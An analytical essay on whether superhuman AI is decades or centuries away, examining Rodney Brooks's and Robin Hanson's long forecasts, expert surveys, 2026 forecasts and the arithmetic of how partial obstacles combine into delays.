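# Is superhuman AI 300 years away rather than 80? Weighing partial obstacles against the trend

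## What does it mean to say that superhuman AI is 300 years away, not 80?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually human level or clearly above it. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of people who publish on AI. Some expected machines to beat humans at every task within a few years and others not for hundreds of years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts. The typical answer in such surveys is some decades away. Forecasters have reached the much longer figures in two main ways. Some measured how slowly the field had moved and assumed that pace would continue. Others listed obstacles, each likely to add some years, and concluded that the total delay must be large.

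The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded Roomba maker iRobot and ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for ten years, is a clear example. The writer Martin Ford interviewed him for a book of conversations with AI researchers and asked when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with human-level abilities in all areas. Brooks answered 2200, which he called "just a guess". The 18 people who gave Ford a date averaged about 2099. In May 2019, Brooks wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that he wished he had said 2300, the year he was by then using in his talks. Counted from 2019, the average date is 80 years away and Brooks's 2300 is 281 years away, or roughly 300.

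His own answer of 2200 was an outlier among the 18 in that average, but it did not change the figure much. The other 17 answers average about 2093, and if he had said 2300, the overall average would have risen to about 2105.

### The argument from driving

Brooks wrote the post in response to news about self-driving cars. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, had predicted in 2015 that the company's cars would be fully autonomous by 2017. In 2019 he promised that within a year there would be a million cars that needed no attention from the driver. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. By 2019 he was estimating 30 to 50 years.

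Brooks took Urmson's figure as his premise. A machine with human-level general intelligence should be able to drive a car, but a car can drive itself without general intelligence, so driving is the easier goal. In a reply to a reader, Brooks treated driving as a subset of general intelligence. He argued that because driving will take 30 to 50 years or longer, general intelligence will take at least that long and perhaps much longer.

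The inference is sound, but it supports less than Brooks concluded from it. Thirty to fifty years from 2019 is 2049 to 2069. That rules out the inventor Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029 and casts doubt on a survey result of around 2050 that Brooks also mentions. Ford's average of 2099 is 30 years after the end of that range. Brooks still called Ford's experts "wildly optimistic" on average, because he believed driving to be a very low bound. The stretch from 2069 to 2300 therefore rests on his judgement of how much harder the rest of intelligence is, which the slipping dates for cars don't measure.

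The premise is also open to dispute. A reader of the post collected four other statements by Urmson, and in one of them Urmson expected small deployments within five years and then wider use to be phased in over 30 to 50 years. On that reading, the 30 to 50 years describe how long driverless cars take to spread, and they don't set a minimum time before a machine can first drive. Brooks replied that Urmson clearly meant cars able to go anywhere without a driver, and that the early deployments would cover only limited areas. Driving is also part of human-level AI only if the definition includes physical work, and some of the main current definitions leave it out, a difficulty that has grown since 2019.

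Brooks had other reasons besides cars for thinking in centuries. He told Ford that no existing system had a person's dexterity, a memory of its own experience from day to day, or any grasp of long-term goals, and that researchers had made little progress on these since the 1980s and 1990s. "Some things just take hundreds of years to achieve," he said. In a later post, *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he likened current AI to aircraft and human-level intelligence to the Moon. A century of better aircraft would not get anyone there, because the trip needs rockets, and nobody yet knows what the equivalent of a rocket would be or how strong the gravity is. Brooks admits that he held the belief before he found the analogy, so it explains his view more than it supports it. He also writes in the post that nobody knows how long the wait will be, which fits poorly with any particular date, including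 2300. The economist Hanson also looked past 2100, putting his even-odds date at roughly 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans*.

### What is supposed to arrive

Human-level AI can do essentially every cognitive task, or every job, as well as people can. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports that the combined forecast in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at all tasks by 2047, but at all occupations only by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second date should be 69 years later. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that machines could do but nobody would want them to, or that they did not think carefully about the questions. Either way, the change in wording moved the date by nearly as much as the 80 years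 in the shorter forecast.

Superhuman AI means AI that is clearly better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A machine that beats the best people at a set of tasks also matches ordinary people at them, so the chance that superhuman AI exists by any given year is at most the chance that human-level AI does. Ford asked his experts about human-level AI, so their dates are only lower bounds for superhuman AI. How much later superhuman AI would arrive is a separate dispute. Respondents to the 2023 survey thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, was about as likely as not once machines could do every task, and that would make the gap short. The order is also guaranteed only if both levels are judged on the same tasks. An AI that outdoes every expert at desk work could well arrive before one that can do every job, including plumbing.

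Transformative AI is a third target. Forecasters define it by its effect on the economy, which must be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky described it more loosely as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". A machine could meet either description and still fail at some things that any adult can do.

### Dates as spreads of probability

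In 2021, Karnofsky estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. That leaves about a third for after 2100 or never. Properly speaking, a timeline is not a single year but a spread of probability over years, like his.

People who quote a single year from such a spread usually mean the median, the year by which arrival is 50% likely. The mean is the average of all the possible years, weighted by probability, and a long tail of late dates makes it later. Suppose a forecaster thinks ten arrival years are equally likely: 2030, 2033, 2036, 2040, 2045, 2055, 2070, 2100, 2200 and 2400. The median is 2050 and the mean is about 2101, so two people with this same forecast could quote dates half a century apart. Changing the last year from 2400 to 3000 adds another 60 years to the mean but doesn't change the median. If the forecaster gives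 any probability to "never", the mean has no finite value.

The same thing happens when surveyors average different people's answers. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited living AI scientists for the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. For the 50% year, the median answer was 2050 and the mean was 2072. For the 90% year, the median was 2070 and the mean was 2168, almost a century later, because a few respondents gave very late dates.

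Conditions attached to a forecast shift the date as well. The largest recent panel of this kind appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the institute asked AI experts, and superforecasters with strong records in predicting world events, how likely it was that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked for the year, supposing that this does happen, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. It is easy to quote this as "AGI by 2050", but the 2050 holds only inside the 80%. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since each figure is a median over different people's answers.)

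### Partial obstacles

A partial obstacle may slow progress or add years without putting the goal out of reach. In an invented case, some quantity has to double ten times before machines reach human level, and the first doubling takes a year. At a constant pace, this takes ten years. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* argues that growth in the AI industry's revenue will slow, with the growth rate falling by around 30% at each doubling. With that slowdown, the invented case would take about 80 years. If the growth rate halved at each doubling instead, it would take about 1,000 years. Progress continues in both cases, but a modest change in the assumed slowdown turns decades into centuries.

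Brooks's Moon comparison makes a different sort of claim, that the present approach does not lead to the goal at all and someone has to invent another. The two kinds of claim are hard to tell apart in advance. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* (2025), on the If Anyone Builds It website, concedes that AI systems in July 2025 struggled with long-term memory and consistent planning, both close to items on Brooks's list. It then points out that systems in 2019 struggled to talk coherently, and that success there was not twenty years away. The example is fair, but the speed with which one obstacle was overcome is weak evidence about the next.

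### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that tracks the automation of AI research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said that autumn that he expects AGI in two to three years, down from five to ten in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The table compares these forecasts with those of the expert panel and Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions.

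| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Commercial AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2050 |
| Metaculus users, in 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | AI that meets four conditions, robotic skills among them | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
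| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The wording for Hassabis comes from The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). The last row is the only one about superhuman AI, and it has the earliest date, which is possible only because the four forecasts come from different people. 80,000 Hours notes that Metaculus users seem unusually interested in AI, and that company leaders have reasons to talk up their own work. It also finds the Metaculus definition too strict, because it requires robotics, and too loose, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

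The AI Futures dates moved fast during the year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone, full automation of a company's coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened timelines again, but only slightly. The jump in November followed a report by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders cannot check a figure that much of the new forecast depends on.

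Other close observers don't go that far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. The technologist Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter real tasks than the benchmark charts imply, and that the gap is widening. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months.

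Hassabis names continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems. Memory was also on the list that Brooks gave Ford. Hassabis and Brooks disagree much less about what is missing than about how long it will take to develop, and their estimates differ by some 270 years.

Both 80 and 300 years are long by the standards of late 2026. Counted from then, they give 2106 and 2326, and both dates fall in the range "after 2100 or never", to which the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a probability of one fifth. Either figure could still be right, because the current forecasts are recent. The Metaculus median was 50 years away as recently as 2020, and in the year to February 2026 the median date moved later by two years.

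## How do researchers' reports of slow progress turn into centuries?

Brooks named a year and called it a guess, while the economist Robin Hanson calculated a similarly distant date from experts' estimates of past progress. He asks experts what share of the distance to human level their subfield has covered in the past 20 years, and whether progress has been speeding up. If a field covered 5% in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes 400 years, of which 380 remain. If it covered 10%, the whole distance takes 200 years, of which 180 remain.

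Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the areas he knew best, those built on probability, had come 5 to 10% of the way to human ability over the previous 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. The conference demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in sentences, 26.7% of which human judges rated true. A few other attendees with 20 years in the field gave roughly the same estimate, and he concluded that at current rates AI had "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

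Over the next five years he asked researchers he met at workshops and talks the same question. He had them judge each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, because it is easy in hindsight to pick out areas that progressed a lot. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers. The last column of the table applies Hanson's division to each answer: 20 years divided by the share, minus the 20 years already spent, minus the years between the answer and 2020.

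| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Conference attendees | Uncertainty in AI | 5–10% | steady | 172–372 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | steady | 372 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | steady | 172 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | under 1% | not stated | over 1,900 |
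| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | not stated | 73 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | past human level before the period began | not stated | none |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | under 1% | faster | over 1,900 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | slower | 374 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | slower | 175 |
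| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | not stated | 375 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | faster | 375 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | at human level when the period began, above it by 2016 | not stated | none |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | faster | 176 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | faster | 376 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | not stated | over 3,900 |

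Constraint satisfaction means finding values that together meet a set of rules, as in drawing up a timetable. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, agreed with Cardie and Faltings. He told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years, and that answering deeper questions still had far to go.

### How fifteen answers become 372 years

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) reports a median of 372 years from 2020 for Hanson's sample, which gives the year 2392. With the conference attendees counted as one answer of 7.5%, the median of the fifteen answers in the table is Mitchell's 5%. The 372-year figure therefore comes from applying the division to one researcher's answer.

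The figure is also fragile. People answer such questions in round numbers, and an answer of 5% leaves about 375 years while 10% leaves about 175. No expert could claim to perceive that difference, yet it moves the date by two centuries. Without the two slowest fields, the median would fall to about 240 years.

AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimated that half of the subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level, and added that a broadly capable AI would probably need most of them and so take longer still. If it needed every field in the table, it would arrive around the year 6000. AI Impacts also raises the possibility that success in a few subfields would be enough for people to call the result general intelligence. The survey doesn't show which fields matter, and constraint satisfaction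 illustrates why that is a problem. Machines had already matched or passed people in that field when Hanson's 20-year period began, and nobody thought this brought human-level AI any closer.

Hanson called his calculation an outside view, meaning a forecast from the record of similar cases instead of from the details of the case itself. The label only partly fits, because although the division is mechanical, each share depends on an expert's own idea of where human level lies, and no one has reached that level. Hanson has since given a good reason to distrust such ideas. In 1983, as a physics graduate student, he read about some impressive AI demonstrations and left for Silicon Valley because he thought machines must be close to out-thinking people. He concluded from this that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". He takes this to mean that the goal is further away than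 it looks, but the same difficulty in judging distance applies equally to a specialist's estimate of 5%.

### The same question in a larger survey

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question. Each named a subfield, said how long they had worked in it, and estimated how much of the distance to human level the subfield had covered since they started. AI Impacts dropped the answers of 100% or more, which left 107 of 111, and extrapolated from the rest in the same way as from Hanson's answers.

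| Group in the 2016 survey | Responses | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 107 | 36 |
| At least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| At least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 |
| Less than 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |
| Answers about machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 |
| Answers about a narrow subfield | 70 | 44 |

The same method now gives 2056, which was also the median when the survey asked for a date directly. When AI Impacts showed Hanson the gap, he said he had only asked people with at least 20 years in their field, and suggested filtering the larger survey the same way. That raised the result from 36 years to 142. Experience therefore explains part of the difference, although the filtered group has eight people and its median is still less than half of 372 years.

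If progress is steady, researchers' experience shouldn't affect the date their reports imply. Suppose a field moves towards human level at exactly one percentage point a year. Someone who joined at the start and stayed for 20 years reports 20%, which leaves 80 years. Someone who joined ten years later has seen ten points out of the 90 that remained and reports 11%, which also leaves 80 years. Yet in the survey, the dates implied by veterans' and newcomers' reports are more than a century apart.

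AI Impacts offers two explanations for why newcomers report faster progress than veterans. Most of the progress may have come recently, which would raise the average over a newcomer's shorter career, or newcomers may overrate the importance of their own years. The short estimates are the better guide if the first explanation is correct and the recent pace lasts, while the second would mean the veterans are right. Some of the answers Hanson collected lean towards the first, since Kelley, Kautz and Legault each said that their field had sped up only in the last few years.

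The two surveys also covered different parts of AI. Hanson's acquaintances included people in analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, fields that nobody in the 2016 survey named. That survey went only to machine learning researchers, so it may leave out slow fields that human-level AI needs. Neither survey is a random sample of AI. The 2016 answers are also inconsistent. In them, machine learning as a whole reaches human level 12 years before its typical part, which should not happen if the whole has to reach it in each part. The last two groups in the table add up to 139, more than the 107 responses, so they cannot be separate subsets of those responses.

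Both calculations ignore acceleration. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was speeding up. Of the nine people in Hanson's survey who answered this question, four saw acceleration, three saw a steady pace and two saw a slowdown. Even mild acceleration has a large effect over such long periods. If a field covers 5% of the distance in its first 20 years and then doubles its pace every 20 years, it covers 10%, 20% and 40% in the next three periods and finishes in just under 90 years instead of 400. For an answer given in 2012, the first 20 years began in 1992, so the field would reach human level around 2080. Hanson could reply that nobody has shown that the acceleration will last, and most of his early respondents saw none.

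### The objection from computing power

Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, objected to the phrase "at current rates". Over the 20 years that Hanson's first respondents considered, the computing power available for AI research grew about 1,000-fold. If 5% of progress required that growth, then projecting the same rate of progress over 372 years assumes that computing power will keep growing at that pace.

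Xu and Shulman calculated that, at its historical growth rate of 3.5% a year, the world economy would grow enough in 372 years to multiply the money available for the largest training run by about 10<sup>5</sup>. The price of computation had fallen tenfold every 7.7 years, and at that rate each dollar would buy 10<sup>48</sup> times as much, for a combined factor of 10<sup>53</sup>. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), so the largest training run at the end of Hanson's wait would use about 10<sup>76</sup> FLOP. That is vastly more computation than evolution needed to produce human brains. It is also more than ordinary computers could have done with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth, even at the physical limit of efficiency. Xu and Shulman left out the rapid rise in the share of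 the economy that goes into AI training, which would make the number larger.

The problem is less severe for the shorter estimates. The same calculation over 142 years gives about 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP, which Xu and Shulman call extremely high but more arguable. Even the estimates of 32 and 36 years have a milder form of the problem, because computing power for the largest models had recently been growing about tenfold a year, and nobody could pay for 30 years of that growth.

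This calculation only partly refutes the 372-year estimate. Xu and Shulman acknowledge that their price trend runs past physical limits. If computing stops getting cheaper long before 2392, progress may not continue at the old rate, and the wait could be longer than Hanson's figure. The calculation does show that "business as usual for 372 years" is not a possible future. To get an earlier date from the experts' answers, Xu and Shulman also need a claim about the shape of the curve.

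They illustrate the point with an investment. One dollar growing at 10% a year becomes $10 billion after about 241 years. It reaches $1 billion, or 10% of the goal, after 217 years, and the rest takes only another 24. An investor who reasoned as Hanson does would multiply 217 by ten and expect the full amount to take about 2,170 years. The logarithm of the money, which rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase, is a better measure of progress, and by that measure $1 billion is already 90% of the way.

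In AI, too, a reported share of progress means little unless we know what curve progress follows. Mitchell's 5% in 2012 is consistent with very different dates for human-level analogy. If progress is proportional to computing power, and computing power keeps growing 1,000-fold every 20 years, the remaining 95% takes about nine years and human-level analogy arrives in 2021. If each thousandfold increase adds only another 5%, it arrives in 2392. The doubling example's date of 2080 lies between them. The earliest date has passed, so simple proportion is also wrong, unless AI reached human-level analogy without much notice.

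Xu and Shulman think that the truth lies towards the faster end, citing evolution. Human brains have less than ten times as much tissue as chimpanzee brains, but people can do far more with them. An expert would probably judge an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities to be much less than 90% of the way to human level. Yet chimpanzees appeared only after more than 99% of the time that evolution took to produce humans. An observer judging by ability would have reported very little progress until almost the end. The comparison rests on a single case, and evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, but it shows that a goal can seem far away even when most of the time needed to reach it has passed.

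### Hanson's defence, and a test of it

Xu sent Hanson a draft and got no response, but Hanson's other writing contains a defence, which is that progress follows the logarithm of the inputs. He argues that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of them hard to try out on the hardware available at the time. As hardware improves, researchers can test more of these ideas, and some beat the old methods. Algorithms then improve about as fast as hardware allows, and exponential growth in computing produces only steady growth in what machines can take over. The topic list for his interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution includes the same idea, with computing power growing exponentially while automation "grows steadily".

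On this reading, the centuries stand for a number of economic doublings. Hanson wrote elsewhere that the world economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries contain 20 doublings. If computer emulations of human brains arrived halfway through and made the economy double every month, the last ten doublings needed for ordinary AI would take only ten months. Hanson would therefore probably accept that human-level AI needs an enormous increase in computing power, and deny that this is absurd.

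Some of the evidence fits Hanson's logarithmic rule. Computing power grew 1,000-fold in the 20 years before 2012, and his first respondents noticed no acceleration, as the rule predicts. The reports of acceleration in 2016 fit too, because computing power for the largest models was by then growing tenfold a year, so a thousandfold increase took three years instead of 20. But under the same rule, faster growth also means an earlier date. A field that has come 5% of the way needs 19 more thousandfold increases, which would take 380 years at the old rate but 57 at tenfold a year. Hanson's rule could therefore hold without progress taking centuries, if people spend much more on AI than they used to.

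The rule is harder to reconcile with physical limits. Nineteen successive thousandfold increases multiply to a factor of 10<sup>57</sup>, more than computers on Earth could supply. If a typical field needs that much, machines will never reach human level by this route, even though brains do it with little energy. Other sceptics can reply that computing power was never the bottleneck, and that nobody would know how to build a mind even with unlimited amounts of it. Brooks could say this, since he thinks the needed invention is still missing, but Hanson can't easily do so because he holds that better algorithms come mostly from better hardware.

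That premise is uncertain too. Algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates, which fits his account, but a third factor, such as how quickly researchers learn from one another, could drive both. However, the same factor ought to have made many other technologies improve just as fast.

### What became of the fields

A field that was at 5% in 2012 and is close to finished now would be strong evidence against both the extrapolation and the logarithmic rule, because neither allows a field to cover 95% of the distance in 14 years. Analogical reasoning comes closest to being such a case. Mitchell is known for a program that solves letter puzzles such as "If 'abc' changes to 'abd', what should 'ijk' change to?" In the early 2020s, one critic of Hanson's method gave ten such puzzles to an OpenAI language model, and it got nine right. Asked what "z" becomes if "a" becomes "ab", it answered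 "zb", but the intended answer was presumably "zy", which runs backwards from the end of the alphabet. Ten puzzles make a very small test, and human analogy covers far more than strings of letters. Still, these puzzles were a central problem of the field as people defined it in the 1990s, which is the standard Hanson asked for.

Judging by broader evidence, language has advanced the most. Cardie put it at 20% in 2013, and Kautz put it at 10% three years later. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Persuasion interview, the London School of Economics professor said that translation "seems like a solved problem" and that AI already handles routine writing and research tasks "perfectly". The second claim is too generous, but an economist could hardly have made it about the systems Cardie had in mind. A straight line from her answer puts human level at 2093. The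 logarithmic rule fits better here, since a field at 20% needs only four more thousandfold increases, which take 12 years at tenfold a year.

Garicano added that the amount of translation work has not dropped, according to labour statistics. This bears on another of Hanson's arguments, which judges the distance to human-level AI by income. The world pays people far more than machines, machines far more than computers, and computers far more than AI, and AI's share has long been low and has risen very slowly. But machines seem to have become good at translation before the market for human work shrank, so a measure based on pay can lag well behind ability. Like the dollar in Xu and Shulman's example, a small share of income can also grow exponentially for a long time and still look negligible.

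Judging from everyday life, robotic grasping seems to have changed least. In 2014 Dollar put its progress at under 1%, though he thought it was speeding up. The critic who tried the letter puzzles thought that robots in simulation might already grasp about as well as people, but a simulation leaves out much of what makes a real kitchen hard. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again but still unloads his own dishwasher. This is only a remark, and unloading a dishwasher takes more than a good grip, but it suggests that AI has advanced faster at thinking than at handling objects, a difference that a survey hides when it takes the median across fields.

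The other answers are difficult to score. Meese studies early vision in humans, so his 5% may refer to how well scientists understand the eye and brain. If so, machines that recognise pictures are irrelevant to it. Nobody agreed on a measure for knowledge representation or computer-assisted training. Hanson's rule about old definitions prevents one kind of cheating, but it doesn't help when the respondents had no agreed measure.

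Todd found that AI experts underestimated the pace of AI progress, though by less than superforecasters did. If specialists underestimate progress over a year and a half, their sense of its pace is a weak basis for extrapolating over four centuries.

### Hanson's own date

Hanson's own forecasts have differed from the 372 years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. Bergal (2019), who took part in that conversation, contrasted his view with the 50 years that AI researchers typically gave. Hanson later gave a median of 2150, with wide uncertainty, which is more than two centuries earlier than the 2392 that his survey yields.

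Part of the reason may be that Hanson allows for another route, brain emulation, which his survey doesn't cover. He thinks an emulated brain is a bit more likely than a language model to be the first machine to reach human level. He was also "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within the next 30 years, and offered to bet on it. The Cognitive Revolution's topic list has an entry on "full human level AI in the next 60-90 years", right after one on a pause in innovation lasting several centuries.

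The pause has since become the larger part of his outlook. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, a podcast interview from about ten years after *The Age of Em*, he said that he had come to fear, and maybe even expect, that the future in the book would be "put off for longer than I had hoped". He believes that a few large cultures have replaced the many small ones that once competed, that humanity is losing its ability to adapt as a result, and that its civilisation will peak and decline before others take its place. This reason is unrelated to the pace of research in any subfield. Of the twelve posts on his blog between 18 September and 26 October 2026, one has a title that mentions AI, and most of the others concern culture or morality. The median of 2150 appears to be the latest date he has given, and if his estimate has changed since, his own account suggests that it has moved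 later.

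## How do several partial obstacles add up to one delay?

Brooks relied on judgement for his date, and Hanson projected a slow rate of progress. A forecaster can also start from a trend that points to an earlier date and add time for each obstacle that might hold AI up. The total delay then depends on how the obstacles relate to one another, even if the delay from each one stays the same. As an invented example, suppose the trend points to superhuman AI in 80 years, and four obstacles may get in the way. A forecaster gives each a 40% chance of binding, meaning that it holds AI up, and expects each one that binds to add 100 years.

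### Delays in series and in parallel

Obstacles are in series when researchers have to overcome them one after another, so the delays add. If K is the number that bind, AI arrives after T = 80 + 100K years. Suppose the obstacles are also independent, which means that whether one binds has no bearing on the others. The binomial formula then gives the chance that exactly k of the four bind:

P(K = k) = C(4, k) × 0.4<sup>k</sup> × 0.6<sup>4−k</sup>

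C(4, k) is the number of ways to pick k obstacles out of four. There are six ways to pick two, so the chance that exactly two bind is 6 × 0.16 × 0.36, or 34.6%.

| Obstacles that bind | Chance | Years until arrival | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0% | 80 | 13.0% |
| 1 | 34.6% | 180 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 34.6% | 280 | 82.1% |
| 3 | 15.4% | 380 | 97.4% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 480 | 100% |

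The median arrival time is 280 years, when the chance of arrival first passes 50%. On average, 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 obstacles bind, adding 160 years to the original 80, so the mean is 240 years.

The case for long timelines is right that at least one obstacle will probably bind. Each obstacle on its own probably won't, but the chance that none of them will is only 13%. A forecaster who considered them one at a time could miss this, dismiss them all and stay at 80 years.

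The median of 280 is less solid than it looks. If the forecaster had said 38% instead of 40%, the chance that at most one obstacle binds would rise from 47.5% to 51%. The median would drop by a century, to 180, while the mean would only fall to 232. Nobody can tell a 38% chance from a 40% chance when judging an obstacle of this kind. (The jump is so large because every delay in the example has the same length. Delays of varying length would make the median move more smoothly.)

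Obstacles are in parallel when researchers work on them at the same time. The total delay is then the longest single delay, so two binding obstacles add no more time than one. The chance that at least one binds is 1 − 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or 87%, which gives a median time to superhuman AI of 180 years and a mean of 80 + 87 = 167 years.

Even this assumes that the 100 years begin only after the trend's 80 years have passed. If researchers can start on the obstacles today, and each one that binds takes 100 years from now, the work also overlaps with the trend. AI then arrives in 100 years if any obstacle binds and in 80 if none does, with a median of 100 years and a mean of 97. When the 100 years start therefore matters as much as whether an obstacle binds.

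### A common cause

Now suppose the four obstacles share a cause, so that either all of them bind or none does, and each still has a 40% chance of binding. If the delays run in series, AI has a 60% chance of arriving after 80 years and a 40% chance of arriving after 480. The median is 80 years. The mean is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 480 = 240 years, the same as when the obstacles were independent, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. The same four judgements about individual obstacles have now given medians of 80, 180 and 280 years.

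The obstacles on real lists often seem as if they might share a cause. Hassabis's list, for example, includes continuous learning and memory, and a system that kept learning from its experience would also have a kind of memory. One discovery might remove both obstacles, and without it both might remain.

A little confidence in a common cause is enough to move the median. Suppose the forecaster thinks it 20% likely that either all the obstacles bind or none do, and 80% likely that they are independent. The chance that at most one binds is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 47.5%, just over 50%, so the median falls from 280 years to 180. For it to fall to 80, the forecaster would have to be about 79% sure of the common cause.

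### Obstacles that slow the pace

Some obstacles slow the whole process rather than adding a fixed number of years, and when there are several of these, their effects multiply. Going from 80 years to 300 takes a factor of 3.75. Four equal slowdowns produce that if each lengthens the wait by a factor of about 1.39, the fourth root of 3.75, which means cutting the pace to 72% of what it would otherwise be. One such slowdown on its own turns 80 years into 111, a delay of about 31 years. Four together add 220 years, compared with about 125 if their separate delays were simply added up.

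In the running example, an obstacle that turns 80 years into 180 multiplies the wait by 2.25. If obstacles slow the pace, these factors multiply, so two binding obstacles make the wait 405 years and four make it about 2,050. The table compares this with the other cases.

| How the obstacles combine | Median | Mean | Chance of more than 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In parallel, common cause | 80 | 120 | 0% |
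| In parallel, independent | 180 | 167 | 0% |
| In series, common cause | 80 | 240 | 40% |
| In series, independent | 280 | 240 | 18% |
| Slowing the pace, common cause | 80 | 868 | 40% |
| Slowing the pace, independent | 405 | 405 | 52% |

It isn't always obvious whether an obstacle delays progress once or slows its rate. In the comments on Matthew Barnett's *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), a reader discussing a tax on AI chips argued that effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, was doubling more than once a year. A 100% tax halves what each dollar buys, so at that pace it would delay progress by less than a year without slowing later growth. Barnett, a forecaster who expected regulation to matter a great deal, questioned the growth figure. He also saw a more than 10% chance that governments would cut the computing power of the largest developers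 by more than 99%. A 99% cut is a loss of about 6.6 doublings, which would take less than seven years to make up at the pace the reader assumed. Barnett added that researchers with less hardware can try out fewer algorithms. If so, the cut would also slow the rate of progress, and the delay would be longer.

A slowdown may also affect only part of a trend. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* discusses a forecast that combines three trends: cheaper computing, more efficient algorithms and growing budgets. If each supplied a third of the growth in effective computing power, halting one would stretch 80 years to 120, and halting two would stretch it to 240, still short of 300. The delay also depends on when the slowdown starts. If the pace drops by a factor of 3.75 after 40 of the 80 years, the remaining 40 take 150, for a total of 190.

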